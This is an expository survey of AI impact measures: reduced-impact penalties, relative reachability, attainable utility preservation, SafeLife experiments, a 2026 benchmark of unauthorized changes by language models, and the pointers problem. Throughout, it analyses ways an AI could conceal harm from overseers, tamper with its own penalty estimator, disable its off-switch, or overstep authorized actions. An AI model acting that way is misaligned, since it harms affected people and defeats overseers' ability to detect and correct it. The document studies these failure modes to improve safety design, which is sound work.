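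A signal on a wire is an observation, however, and an AI can change it without changing the stock exchange. Armstrong had seen this in 2012, when he wrote that an AI might take over while keeping the measurements of GDP steady. One commenter argued that anyone who could make an AI care about the iron in the atmosphere, rather than a sensor reading of it, had already solved much of the problem of making it care about human preferences. Armstrong disagreed, because physicists can define iron more exactly than anyone can define love. Iron does seem easier, but the designer still has to connect the definition to the right part of the AI's model. Hibbard and Arbital had described the same difficulty with goals about dogs and gloves.

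Another weakness of the formula is that a change in one variable can count for less as the list grows. Suppose 30 yes-or-no variables behave like independent coin tosses when the AI is off. They have about a billion possible combinations, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to "yes", no combination's probability changes by more than about one in a billion, so R is about one in a billion too. If it forces all 30, R is almost 1. In 2012, however, Armstrong wanted a large deviation in any one variable to count in full, just as a guard should worry about one broken camera even when the others show no intruder. Adding up the differences over all combinations and halving the total gives 0.5 for the single forced variable, which fits that aim better. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that softer versions of the maximum might work.

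### "Undetectable means unimpactful?"

Armstrong and Levinstein try a different filter. Suppose someone lived in London in the nineteenth century and no record of them survives. Given a partial description of this person and all the evidence available today, nobody can tell whether they existed. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as close to a definition of low impact, because the person's effects have disappeared into the noise of the world. They add that the description must be chosen with care. Nobody can now establish whether a murderer called Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that does not mean the murders had a low impact.

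For an AI, they take a slice of the future, such as everything that exists 50 years after the starting signal. Let g be the data in that slice and b the background knowledge from before the signal. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power works out how probable g is if the AI came on and how probable it is if the AI did not. The real AI cannot run this reasoner, but it can estimate what the reasoner would conclude, much as a weak chess player can expect a grandmaster to find a better move without knowing which. The first version of the penalty is

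R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| ),

where E′ is the real AI's expectation and P belongs to the ideal reasoner. R is 0 if the reasoner would find the future equally likely either way.

One problem is that an ideal reasoner with the whole slice might always be able to tell, however careful the AI had been. The formula also seems open to a problem that Armstrong described in 2012. An AI may suspect that it has moved a hurricane but have no idea where. If it predicts the weather with and without itself and then compares the predictions, it will find little difference. But if it estimates the size of the difference directly, as this formula requires, it may expect a large one.

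Their second version measures how quickly the reasoner would find out. The reasoner receives a random share ρ of the data in the slice, written g^ρ, and computes the likelihood ratio

P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b).

A ratio of 1 means the data give no evidence either way, and a ratio of 10 means they are ten times as probable if the AI was switched on than if it was not. R is the smallest share of the data at which the AI expects this ratio, or its inverse, to exceed 10. An AI that covered the Earth with factories would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny share would be enough. An AI that left few traces might escape notice until the reasoner had almost all the data.

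With this definition, R rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so subtracting μR would penalize it for going unnoticed. The penalty has to be something like 1 − R.

Suppose that each trace an AI leaves carries a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and that the traces are independent, so their ratios multiply. The reasoner then needs 25 traces to reach a combined ratio of 10, since 1.1²⁴ is about 9.8 and 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. If the slice contains 100 traces, the reasoner will have found 25 after seeing about a quarter of the data. If it contains 10,000, about 0.25% of the data is enough. If the AI leaves 24 traces or fewer, the reasoner never reaches the threshold. Traces that repeat the same information, such as copies of one newspaper report, are not independent, so their ratios can't be multiplied this way.

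Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the threshold of 10 is arbitrary. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, had used 90, which takes 48 such traces. That version, which he worked out with Yudkowsky, compares the AI with a harmless program that computes digits of e in a similar room and is then deleted. The AI has low impact if a superintelligence sampling the future at random would need as much evidence to detect the AI as to detect the program. Armstrong saw that the AI could cheat by spreading through the universe and broadcasting whether the program had run, which would make both equally easy to detect. He proposed counting only evidence for the program that was not also evidence for the AI, but thought this needed more work.

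The calculation does not measure harm, whatever the threshold. A death that leaves one ambiguous trace would fall below a threshold that twenty-five scuffed floor tiles could exceed.

### Who does the detecting

In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong ruled out having people examine the future for an AI's effects, because the AI could conceal those effects or leave nobody alive to look for them. He chose a hypothetical smarter version of the AI, which receives slightly noisy data on the position and velocity of every particle in the slice. "Undetectable" in his sense is therefore far stricter than "unseen by overseers", and the arguments for his standard do not carry over to one based on human perception.

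In a hypothetical case, a robot has spilled solvent and can either leave the spill alone or bury it under fresh soil. Each trace again has a ratio of 1.1.

| Plan | Traces for the ideal reasoner | Ideal reasoner's ratio | Traces for a human inspector | Inspector's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the spill | 40 | 45 | 30 | 17 |
| Bury the spill | 60 | 304 | 5 | 1.6 |

Burying the spill creates new traces, such as disturbed ground and missing sacks of soil, but hides most of the old ones from the inspector. The robot does better to leave the spill if the ideal reasoner's ratio sets the penalty, but to bury it if the inspector's ratio does. Replacing the reasoner with a person therefore makes the penalty less accurate and also rewards the robot for concealment.

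Armstrong relied on the same difference when he answered critics of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013). In that post, an AI in a box makes a paperclip, and a bomb destroys everything in the box an hour after the start. One commenter suggested that the AI might disable sensors so that nobody would learn about the paperclip. Another thought it might very carefully take over the universe to keep the secret. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on whether the AI itself can tell the two futures apart, which an AI planning a takeover can do. The second commenter objected that the AI might still accept the penalty if the measured difference were small enough.

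Under Armstrong's penalty, an AI that predicts better than its designers expected will foresee more differences, so its penalty rises and it is more likely to do nothing. He considered this a good safety feature. But under a penalty based on what people detect, a more intelligent AI can hide more, which lowers its penalty.

The ideal reasoner has its own weakness, because it exists only as an estimate inside the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what happens if the AI alters the part of itself that makes the estimate, or changes how that part's inputs are processed. An AI that had made itself ignorant about solvents, for example, would expect a solvent spill to leave few traces. It would be falsifying its expectations rather than its observations, which is what Ring and Orseau's delusion box let an agent do. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend defining the estimator abstractly and not as "the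 output of that box over there", because the AI could tamper with the box. They admit that it may not always be clear how the AI has defined the estimator.

### Harm that leaves no trace

Armstrong's detector examines the world 50 years later, so even a perfect one could miss harm that the AI had already undone. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back.

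Armstrong did not think an AI could manage this. It would have to reconstruct all the art and engineering that people would have produced, and create new people with memories of lives they had never led. It would also have to overtake the light that had already left the Earth. Mirrors around the solar system could trap the light, but then the AI would have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong suggested giving the ideal reasoner more precise data about places far from Earth, and replacing the single moment at 50 years with the whole period from 50 to 60 years. The commenter then imagined an AI that let an approaching comet break up into a cloud of dust, which would hide the Earth from the rest of the universe in the meantime. Armstrong said he would have to think about that.

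His reply makes a successful reset look extremely unlikely, but it gives no reason to think that the 49 years would be harmless if the reset succeeded. The people who lived through them would still have suffered any harm the AI did to them. Similarly, the forgotten Londoner may have beaten his children without leaving any sign that anyone could find today.

Armstrong had proposed a better safeguard in the comments on his 2012 post, which was to base the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment. An AI that took over the world could then not lower its penalty by tidying up later. This handles the reset well, but it requires giving up the idea that a change is harmless if it eventually becomes undetectable.

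Another of his examples counts against that idea more directly. He imagines a constant stream of paperclips passing through a room, where an AI could add a few without anyone being able to tell 50 years later. He adds that a similar arrangement would let an AI make people's deaths more pleasant in undetectable ways, which he meant as a benefit that the penalty would permit. But if a gentler death matters to the person dying, then an undetectable change can matter a great deal, and the same penalty would permit the AI to make deaths more painful.

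The commenter who raised the reset also noted that the AI could simulate humans without restriction, but Armstrong did not address this in his reply. Armstrong's design overwrites the AI's mind after an hour. If simulated people can suffer, they could suffer within that hour and leave no evidence for the ideal reasoner to find.

### Pink cars and the output channel

Some effects ought to be noticeable. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is an AI that has to paint all cars pink with as little other impact as possible. The people who asked for this want to see the result. But car owners will gasp and ask what happened, and each reaction adds to the AI's impact. The AI could prevent these reactions by obscuring people's vision so that they never notice the paint or, if it were more capable, by editing their brains.

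If people are the detectors, obscuring their vision is close to ideal for the AI, since it both prevents their reactions and keeps them from detecting the change. If the detector is instead an ideal reasoner, the AI has to weigh the traces that the reactions would leave against those left by interfering with every car owner's eyes. Crude interference would probably leave more traces than it prevented, but a subtle method might not.

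Armstrong's remedy is an output channel. In the main example of his 2013 post, a comet is approaching and people ask an AI for the coordinates at which to aim a laser. Saving the planet is an enormous impact, so the penalty would normally forbid it. Armstrong therefore assumes the output O on both sides of the ratio:

P(g | X, O, b) / P(g | ¬X, O, b).

On the lower line, the AI never turned on, and random fluctuations in a gas typed the same coordinates. This is extremely improbable, but the formula only requires it to be possible. The laser destroys the comet in both cases, so the comet's destruction is no evidence that the AI ran. If the AI also escapes and builds factories, the factories are evidence that it ran, so the penalty applies.

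For the cars, a designer could include in O whatever the owners see. Armstrong mentions putting an observer's optic nerve on the output channel. The AI would then have no reason to keep people from noticing. But the penalty ignores everything that follows from O, including harm. In the comet example, a commenter worried that the AI might aim the laser so that it only shrank the comet and changed its orbit, destroying a city. Armstrong accepted that the channel is dangerous and said people would have to control it by other means.

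Yudkowsky makes the difficulty clearer by supposing that the pink paint consists of self-replicating machines. People are surprised to see that their cars are pink, and the machines go on to eat bystanders. Both are consequences of the finished task, but the penalty should ignore only the surprise. He suspects that separating the two requires judging which consequences people mind, and measuring impact was meant to avoid that judgement.

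### Poison with unknown victims

Yudkowsky also objected to counting only foreseeable impacts. He asked whether an AI could then release poisons into the environment as long as it did not know who would get hurt.

The answer depends on what the AI compares. Suppose a city has a million residents, of whom about 10,000 die each year, and this number varies randomly by about 100. An AI releases a poison that will kill 100 more. Each resident's risk of dying rises by only 0.0001, so if the variables are the fates of named people, each one hardly changes. The yearly total rises by 100, but that is no more than its usual variation. When a measurement has random variation σ and an AI shifts its average by δ, the typical likelihood ratio is about

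exp(δ² / 2σ²).

Here δ and σ are both 100, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. A statistician with the city's death figures could not tell that anything had happened. The ideal reasoner might still find the poison in soil or bones if enough of it lasted 50 years.

The expected number of deaths has still gone up by 100. Armstrong and Levinstein have another measure that would count these deaths. It uses a large set of utility functions, chosen to include roughly everything people may care about. R is the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the expected value of any of them. If one of the functions counts deaths, R is 100, even if the yearly figure varies so much that the statistician can't detect the increase.

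This measure also treats the voter's breakfast sensibly, since nobody could predict whether apricots would help Alice or Bob. With the poison, the AI can predict about a hundred deaths, though not who will die. The drawback is that someone has to choose the utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the choice to the AI or another superintelligence, and adding extra functions in case of oversights. Later researchers used sets of goals to count the abilities an AI gains or loses, and others studied which hidden variables people care about.

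### Many small effects

A rule that exempts undetectable changes has a further problem when many agents follow it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers used to turn a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine, which caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

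Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them. One reason is that a pain may become slightly worse without the sufferer noticing. Another is that a person can act wrongly by knowingly joining a group whose acts together cause serious harm, even if that person's own contribution makes no noticeable difference.

When a harm is divided among many AI systems, the evidence against each one shrinks faster than its share of the harm. Suppose a thousand cleaning robots each pour a little solvent into the ground above the same well, and together they raise the contamination by 30 times its normal variation. By the formula above, the typical likelihood ratio for the whole fleet is exp(450), which is overwhelming evidence. A single robot raises the contamination by 0.03 times the variation, so its ratio is exp(0.00045), or about 1.00045. Multiplying all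 thousand of these ratios together gives only about 1.6. Splitting a harm equally among n robots divides each one's share by n but divides the exponent by n². A threshold of 10 would therefore permit what each robot does, even though together they make the well unusable.

This happens because each robot compares a world in which all thousand robots run with a baseline in which the other 999 still do. If X meant switching on the whole fleet, the baseline would have no robots running, and the harm would be obvious. But then someone would have to decide which robots belong to the fleet, which is hard if several companies own them and none knows what the others pour away.

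Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, which they describe as a patch for one problem, with no guarantee that there are no others. It does seem to help in a case Armstrong noticed, where two AIs are ready to do the same job. Each calculates that its own impact is almost zero, because the other would take over if it did nothing. An AI that ignored its backup would count the full effect of its actions. But a cleaning robot that ignored the other 999 would still raise the contamination by only 0.03 times the variation.

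Armstrong and Levinstein also deliberately use the way small impacts combine. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each work out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each acts as though the other were switched off. With only one coordinate the laser would miss, so each AI counts its own output as low impact, yet together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that neither AI would have a reason to add anything dangerous to its answer. That may be true when people want the combined result, but the measure would give the same low score to two AIs that each released a harmless chemical, even if the two chemicals became poisonous when mixed.

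## 2018 to 2020: counting lost abilities instead of changed states

Armstrong and Levinstein measured impact by changes in listed variables or by the traces an AI left behind. From 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and at Oregon State University tried measuring it by what an action makes harder to do afterwards. By this measure, breaking a vase has much more impact than moving a chair, because only the chair can be put back as it was.

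### Relative reachability

Some earlier methods penalized a robot for making it impossible to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that such a robot receives the full penalty for its first irreversible act, so it may as well break a hundred vases as one. Their alternative looks at every state that the robot could have reached. The reachability of state y from state x is

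Reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the robot takes to get from x to y, the maximum runs over the robot's possible strategies, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the robot's best chance of ever getting to y. The penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline b is the average loss of reachability:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(s, y), 0),

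where the sum runs over all |S| states.

Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four states: both whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and both broken. With γ = 1, a robot that has done nothing can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so d = 0.75. The older test gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

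The penalty still grows slowly when the damage is large, because every state has the same weight. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the tenth vase adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

### Turner's argument against measuring the state

Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, had earlier proposed penalizing changes in a robot's beliefs about objects. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), he concluded that it was a mistake to start from effects on the world at all. People regard an event as important when it changes what they can achieve. A count of physical changes would rank rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach above losing someone's house keys, even though moving the stars would leave nobody worse off and losing the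 keys would lock someone out of their home.

Turner therefore defines a bad impact as a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals. Abilities change only when something in the world does, but the size of the physical change is a poor guide to how much it matters. The argument seems right about vases and keys but is less convincing about suffering, because an hour of pain that causes no injury may leave a person able to do everything they could do before. One could count being denied an hour without pain as a lost opportunity, but only if the measure includes what happens during the hour as well as what is possible afterwards.

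Since nobody can write down everything people want, Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, write the agent's score for taking action a in state s as

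r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here r is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Krakovna and colleagues note that relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state. AUP, however, also penalizes gains in ability. A robot that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that people have turned off, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this gain. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains can also hinder the agent in making improvements that people want.

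### The groundwater leak

Under a definition based on people's abilities, a loss counts as a side effect whether or not anyone perceives it. From the day solvent reaches a well, the people who use it can no longer drink from it safely, even if nobody tests the water for years. The definition also differs from a plain count of state changes, because pouring the same amount of clean water into the ground would move about as many particles without taking anything away from anyone.

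A definition based on lost abilities could still depend on perception if "ability" meant what people believe they can do. The leak would then have no impact until someone discovered it, and a robot could keep the impact at zero by hiding the test results. "Ability" therefore has to mean what people can actually do.

AUP measures the agent's abilities instead of people's, so whether it penalizes the leak depends on the auxiliary goals. In this example with invented numbers, each goal is worth 1 if the robot does nothing and 0 if the robot makes it unattainable, and λ is 1.

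| Auxiliary goals | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for pouring solvent |
|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole; the well is clean; the garden is alive | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The camera shows a whole vase; the camera shows a dry floor; the camera shows an open door | 0.33 | 0 |

If it had to choose between breaking the vase and pouring the solvent into the well, a robot with state-based goals would break the vase, while one with camera-based goals would pour the solvent. The state-based goals work even if the robot never drinks from the well, because the robot can keep the well clean by doing nothing and loses that ability when it pours.

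The published versions differ on this point. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent the full state and calculate reachability over states. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines auxiliary goals over histories of actions and observations, partly to avoid choosing a description of the world. Turner explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that the goals in the 2019 gridworlds were random reward functions over the environment's states. For an agent that sees the whole grid, this is the same as defining them over observations. The version that Turner and others tested in 2020 computed its auxiliary goal from images of a game screen.

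Observation-based goals can still catch some hidden damage, because Qᵢ depends on what the agent could observe later. If the robot could drive its camera into the garden, killing the plants would make it harder to see green leaves. But the robot would miss any harm that could never affect its sensor readings. Coarse sensors usefully filter out the positions of air molecules, but they might also filter out a poisonous gas.

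State-based goals have a different weakness if the designer draws them at random. In a detailed model of a city, most random goals would concern things like the arrangement of air molecules, and very few would concern one well. Turner still expected random goals to work for advanced agents, because more power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. That argument is reasonable for a robot that takes over the water company, but it doesn't help much with the leak, because the robot loses no power by poisoning a well. To catch the leak reliably, someone probably has to include a goal about water, which means thinking of water beforehand.

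### Gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines and measures in small gridworlds, running a simple learning algorithm 20 times for each combination. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either ability-based penalty took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which is irreversible. In another, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, several versions of the agent collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

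In a third gridworld, a box blocked the agent's path. Agents with either ability-based penalty pushed the box somewhere they could still move it from, while agents with the older return-to-start penalty pushed it into a corner. The researchers chose the weight of each penalty by checking a hidden score for safe behaviour, which the designer of a real robot would not have, so the results show how the penalties behave when well tuned.

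Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. The agent usually earned 1 point for its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals. One version compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, while a planning version compared the results after waiting until step nine.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, single step | AUP, planning |
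|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed twice, but Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to its baseline and to the fact that it counts only losses. They expected it to pass all five tests if it handled both as AUP does. Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to produce good behaviour. This supports their idea that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, at least in a world with a few dozen states. The agent could see everything that mattered in these worlds, so the experiments did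 not test harms it could not see.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating gray cells or removing red ones, but none for preserving the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that both ability-based methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

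In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the images the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to increase that reward, then typically trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty. The researchers compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

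| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tried a simple penalty on changed cells. It earned less reward than AUP in all four tasks but caused fewer side effects in two of them. Little changes by itself in those two tasks, so a changed cell is good evidence that the agent has damaged something. In the task with new yellow cells, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. These results support Turner's objection to counting state changes in a world that changes by itself, but in a static world, counting them may prevent more side effects than AUP does.

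AUP was sensitive to its settings. If the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving. AUP also worked worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In separate runs that gave the agent a new environment every time, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO.

The auxiliary goal in SafeLife was based on observations. The researchers shrank the game images and reduced the colours to brightness before computing it, so any detail lost this way could not affect the penalty. The green patterns were on the screen, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm that the agent cannot see. Turner and colleagues note that distant effects may not show up in the agent's auxiliary values, and list partially observable environments as untested.

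### When the agent's abilities differ from people's

An agent's abilities can stay the same while people lose theirs. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the code, the people who need the room can't get in, but the robot still can, so a goal such as "the robot is in the storeroom" produces almost no penalty. The designer could add a goal about people being able to enter, but someone would again have to anticipate the problem.

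An agent might also deliberately keep its measured abilities constant. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an agent that builds a device to detect which goal the agent is pursuing. The device then shows the agent whatever observations would keep its auxiliary scores unchanged, while the agent pursues its main goal without restraint. This is a variation on the delusion box in which the agent falsifies its penalty.

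What overseers perceive can also affect the AUP penalty through the chance of shutdown. A shut-down agent cannot pursue any auxiliary goal, so increasing the chance of immediate shutdown by p adds about λp to the penalty. Turner regarded this as a useful incentive to behave well. Suppose people shut down a robot whenever they notice damage, and they always notice a broken vase but notice poured solvent only one time in twenty. The risk of shutdown then adds λ to the penalty for breaking the vase but only 0.05λ for pouring the solvent. Turner acknowledged that an agent might do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out, and listed concealment among the ways of gaming the measure.

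### Effects that arrive late

AUP can miss delayed harm because it calculates Qᵢ as if the agent will pursue goal i from the next step onward. In the off-switch gridworld, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although an agent that kept doing nothing would soon be switched off and lose nearly all 250 points.

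The robot could avoid most of the penalty for pouring out the solvent in the same way. Just after pouring it, the robot may still be able to mop it up, so a clean well remains attainable and the penalty is small. At the next step, the robot does nothing about the spill. Doing nothing is the baseline, so it incurs no penalty, and the solvent sinks into the ground.

Looking further ahead helps detect delayed damage. The planning version of AUP compares what would happen if the agent acted and then waited with what would happen if it only waited. It catches the leak if the solvent reaches the well during the waiting period. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to later ones. With a discount factor of 0.996, damage that begins after 1,000 steps counts for less than 2% as much as the same damage beginning immediately. Neither method helps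 with a self-driving car that would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty would ignore any coffee the car spills, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Side effects in newer agents

Later papers connect these ideas to newer AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values in AUP with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But if the adjustments depend on overseers' reports, harm that the overseers miss will not increase λ. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) relates relative reachability to agents that use software tools. In its experiments, training on negative examples did not teach any version of the agent to ask for clarification in unfamiliar ambiguous tasks.

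*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The models performed 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program replayed every change they made and compared it with a list of changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Ambiguous requests had the highest rate, 38.8%, even though the models were instructed to ask in such cases. For three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

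This test counts changes made without permission, whether or not they take away anyone's abilities. An unwanted comment on an internal ticket is a violation even if it harms nobody, while a harmful change that the user authorized is not. The program has a complete record of the changes in the simulated office, so it does not rely on a person noticing them. If it counts only changes visible outside the workspace, the violation rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

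## 2020 to 2025: which hidden variables people care about

A program can check every change in a simulated office because the office is made of records that the program can read. The real world is not made of such records, so overseers who want an AI's goals and penalties to depend on the state of the world can specify which parts they mean only with their own concepts, such as "clean water" or "a happy neighbour". Between 2020 and 2025, several researchers asked what such concepts refer to and how an AI could find out.

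### Caring about what nobody perceives

The question matters only if people care about more than their own experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that they do in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), using a thought experiment about an "experience machine". A person floats in a tank with electrodes on their brain and has whatever experiences they chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing they are in the tank. Nozick thought people had good reasons not to plug in, because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had, and they want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

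If he is right, a person can care which of two states is real even when both produce the same observations. A perception-relative definition does not account for this. An AI that moved its overseers into experience machines while they slept would cause an enormous side effect that they would never perceive.

It is less clear how much the thought experiment proves, because people also tend to prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning they were already in such a machine, and in most versions of the question about half chose to stay.

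More ordinary cases avoid this difficulty. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a worker leaves your name off, you will probably never find out, but you still did not get what you paid for. You may also hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, even though you may never learn whether that is true.

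### The pointers problem

In 2020 Wentworth described the difficulty this creates for an AI that is trying to help. In his example, the AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In one world there is a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures do not show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If a picture does show a mass grave, perhaps in a news broadcast, the person ranks that world low. The AI may then learn that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

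Wentworth models the person as choosing the action a with the highest value of

E[u(Z) | a],

where Z stands for latent variables in the person's own model of the world, such as whether other people are happy. The E is there because the person cannot observe Z and has to estimate. An AI that tries to raise the estimate can do so by hiding bad news. If it tries to raise u(Z) itself, it has to know what Z refers to, and Z is part of a model in somebody's head. Wentworth calls the task of matching such variables to things in the world, or to variables in another model, the pointers problem. He took the name from Abram Demski's posts on stable pointers to value.

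Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures does not solve the problem. People cannot work out all the consequences of an action, and their understanding of the world may be wrong. They may even lack the concepts needed to understand the action, as someone living before modern biology would have with genetic engineering.

People's choices also do not reveal everything they care about. Most people want strangers on the other side of the world to be happy, but their choices hardly affect those strangers and so reveal little about how much they care. Nor do they need to consider the strangers when choosing. If the total value is u₁(Z₁) + u₂(Z₂) + … and a choice affects only Z₂, they can just compare u₂ under each option. An AI whose actions affect more of the world than any one person's may have to consider terms that nobody has needed to consider before.

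The AI must therefore choose between the person's model of the world, which may predict badly, and its own, which may not have variables for the things the person cares about.

The match is probably easy to find for some concepts. Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an AI with a very different model has a reason to notice the pattern. The concept of a ghost has no match. Wentworth hoped for a general method that would find a match where one exists and report an error where none does.

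Somebody then has to decide what to do about the errors. Demski discussed a person who justifies almost everything they value by saying that it makes their dead ancestors happy. If this person learned that their ancestors no longer exist, they might give up those values, keep them for other reasons, or keep most of them and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted. Demski thought an AI should learn how people would want to handle such a discovery, rather than impose an answer from outside. That seems right for side effects too. If villagers forbid polluting a spring because it would anger a spirit, an AI that finds no spirit should not conclude that it may pollute the spring.

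Some people who discussed Wentworth's post thought that a capable AI would understand what people mean by their words. Language models have since largely confirmed this, and they rarely misunderstand a phrase like "clean water". Wentworth replied that understanding is not enough, because designers still have to connect the AI's goal to the right part of what it understands. He imagined an AI trained to get a person to press a button, which the person promises to do in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

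### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, such as a person and an AI, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when the person can be sure of a match, meaning that the person's variable Λ is a function of the AI's, so anyone who knew the value of the AI's variable could work out the value of Λ.

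Both agents' variables have to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. This condition, called mediation, means that the two parts are independent once the variable is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The person's variable also has to meet a second condition, redundancy, which is that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one portion provides almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

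By the theorem, a natural latent is always a function of the other agent's variable, as long as that variable also meets the mediation condition. This is because the AI's variable carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy means Λ contains only shared information. Without redundancy there is no guarantee, because the AI could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its variable, and Λ might not be a function of it.

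The result also holds approximately, which allows a rough calculation for the groundwater. Suppose solvent has spread through an aquifer with probability 1/2, and two distant wells each supply one water test, with independent errors. Whether the solvent has spread is one bit of information. If each test is wrong 1% of the time, a single test leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem guarantees that the AI's variable leaves at most twice that, or 0.16 bits. If each test is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 1.44 bits, which is more than the original one bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

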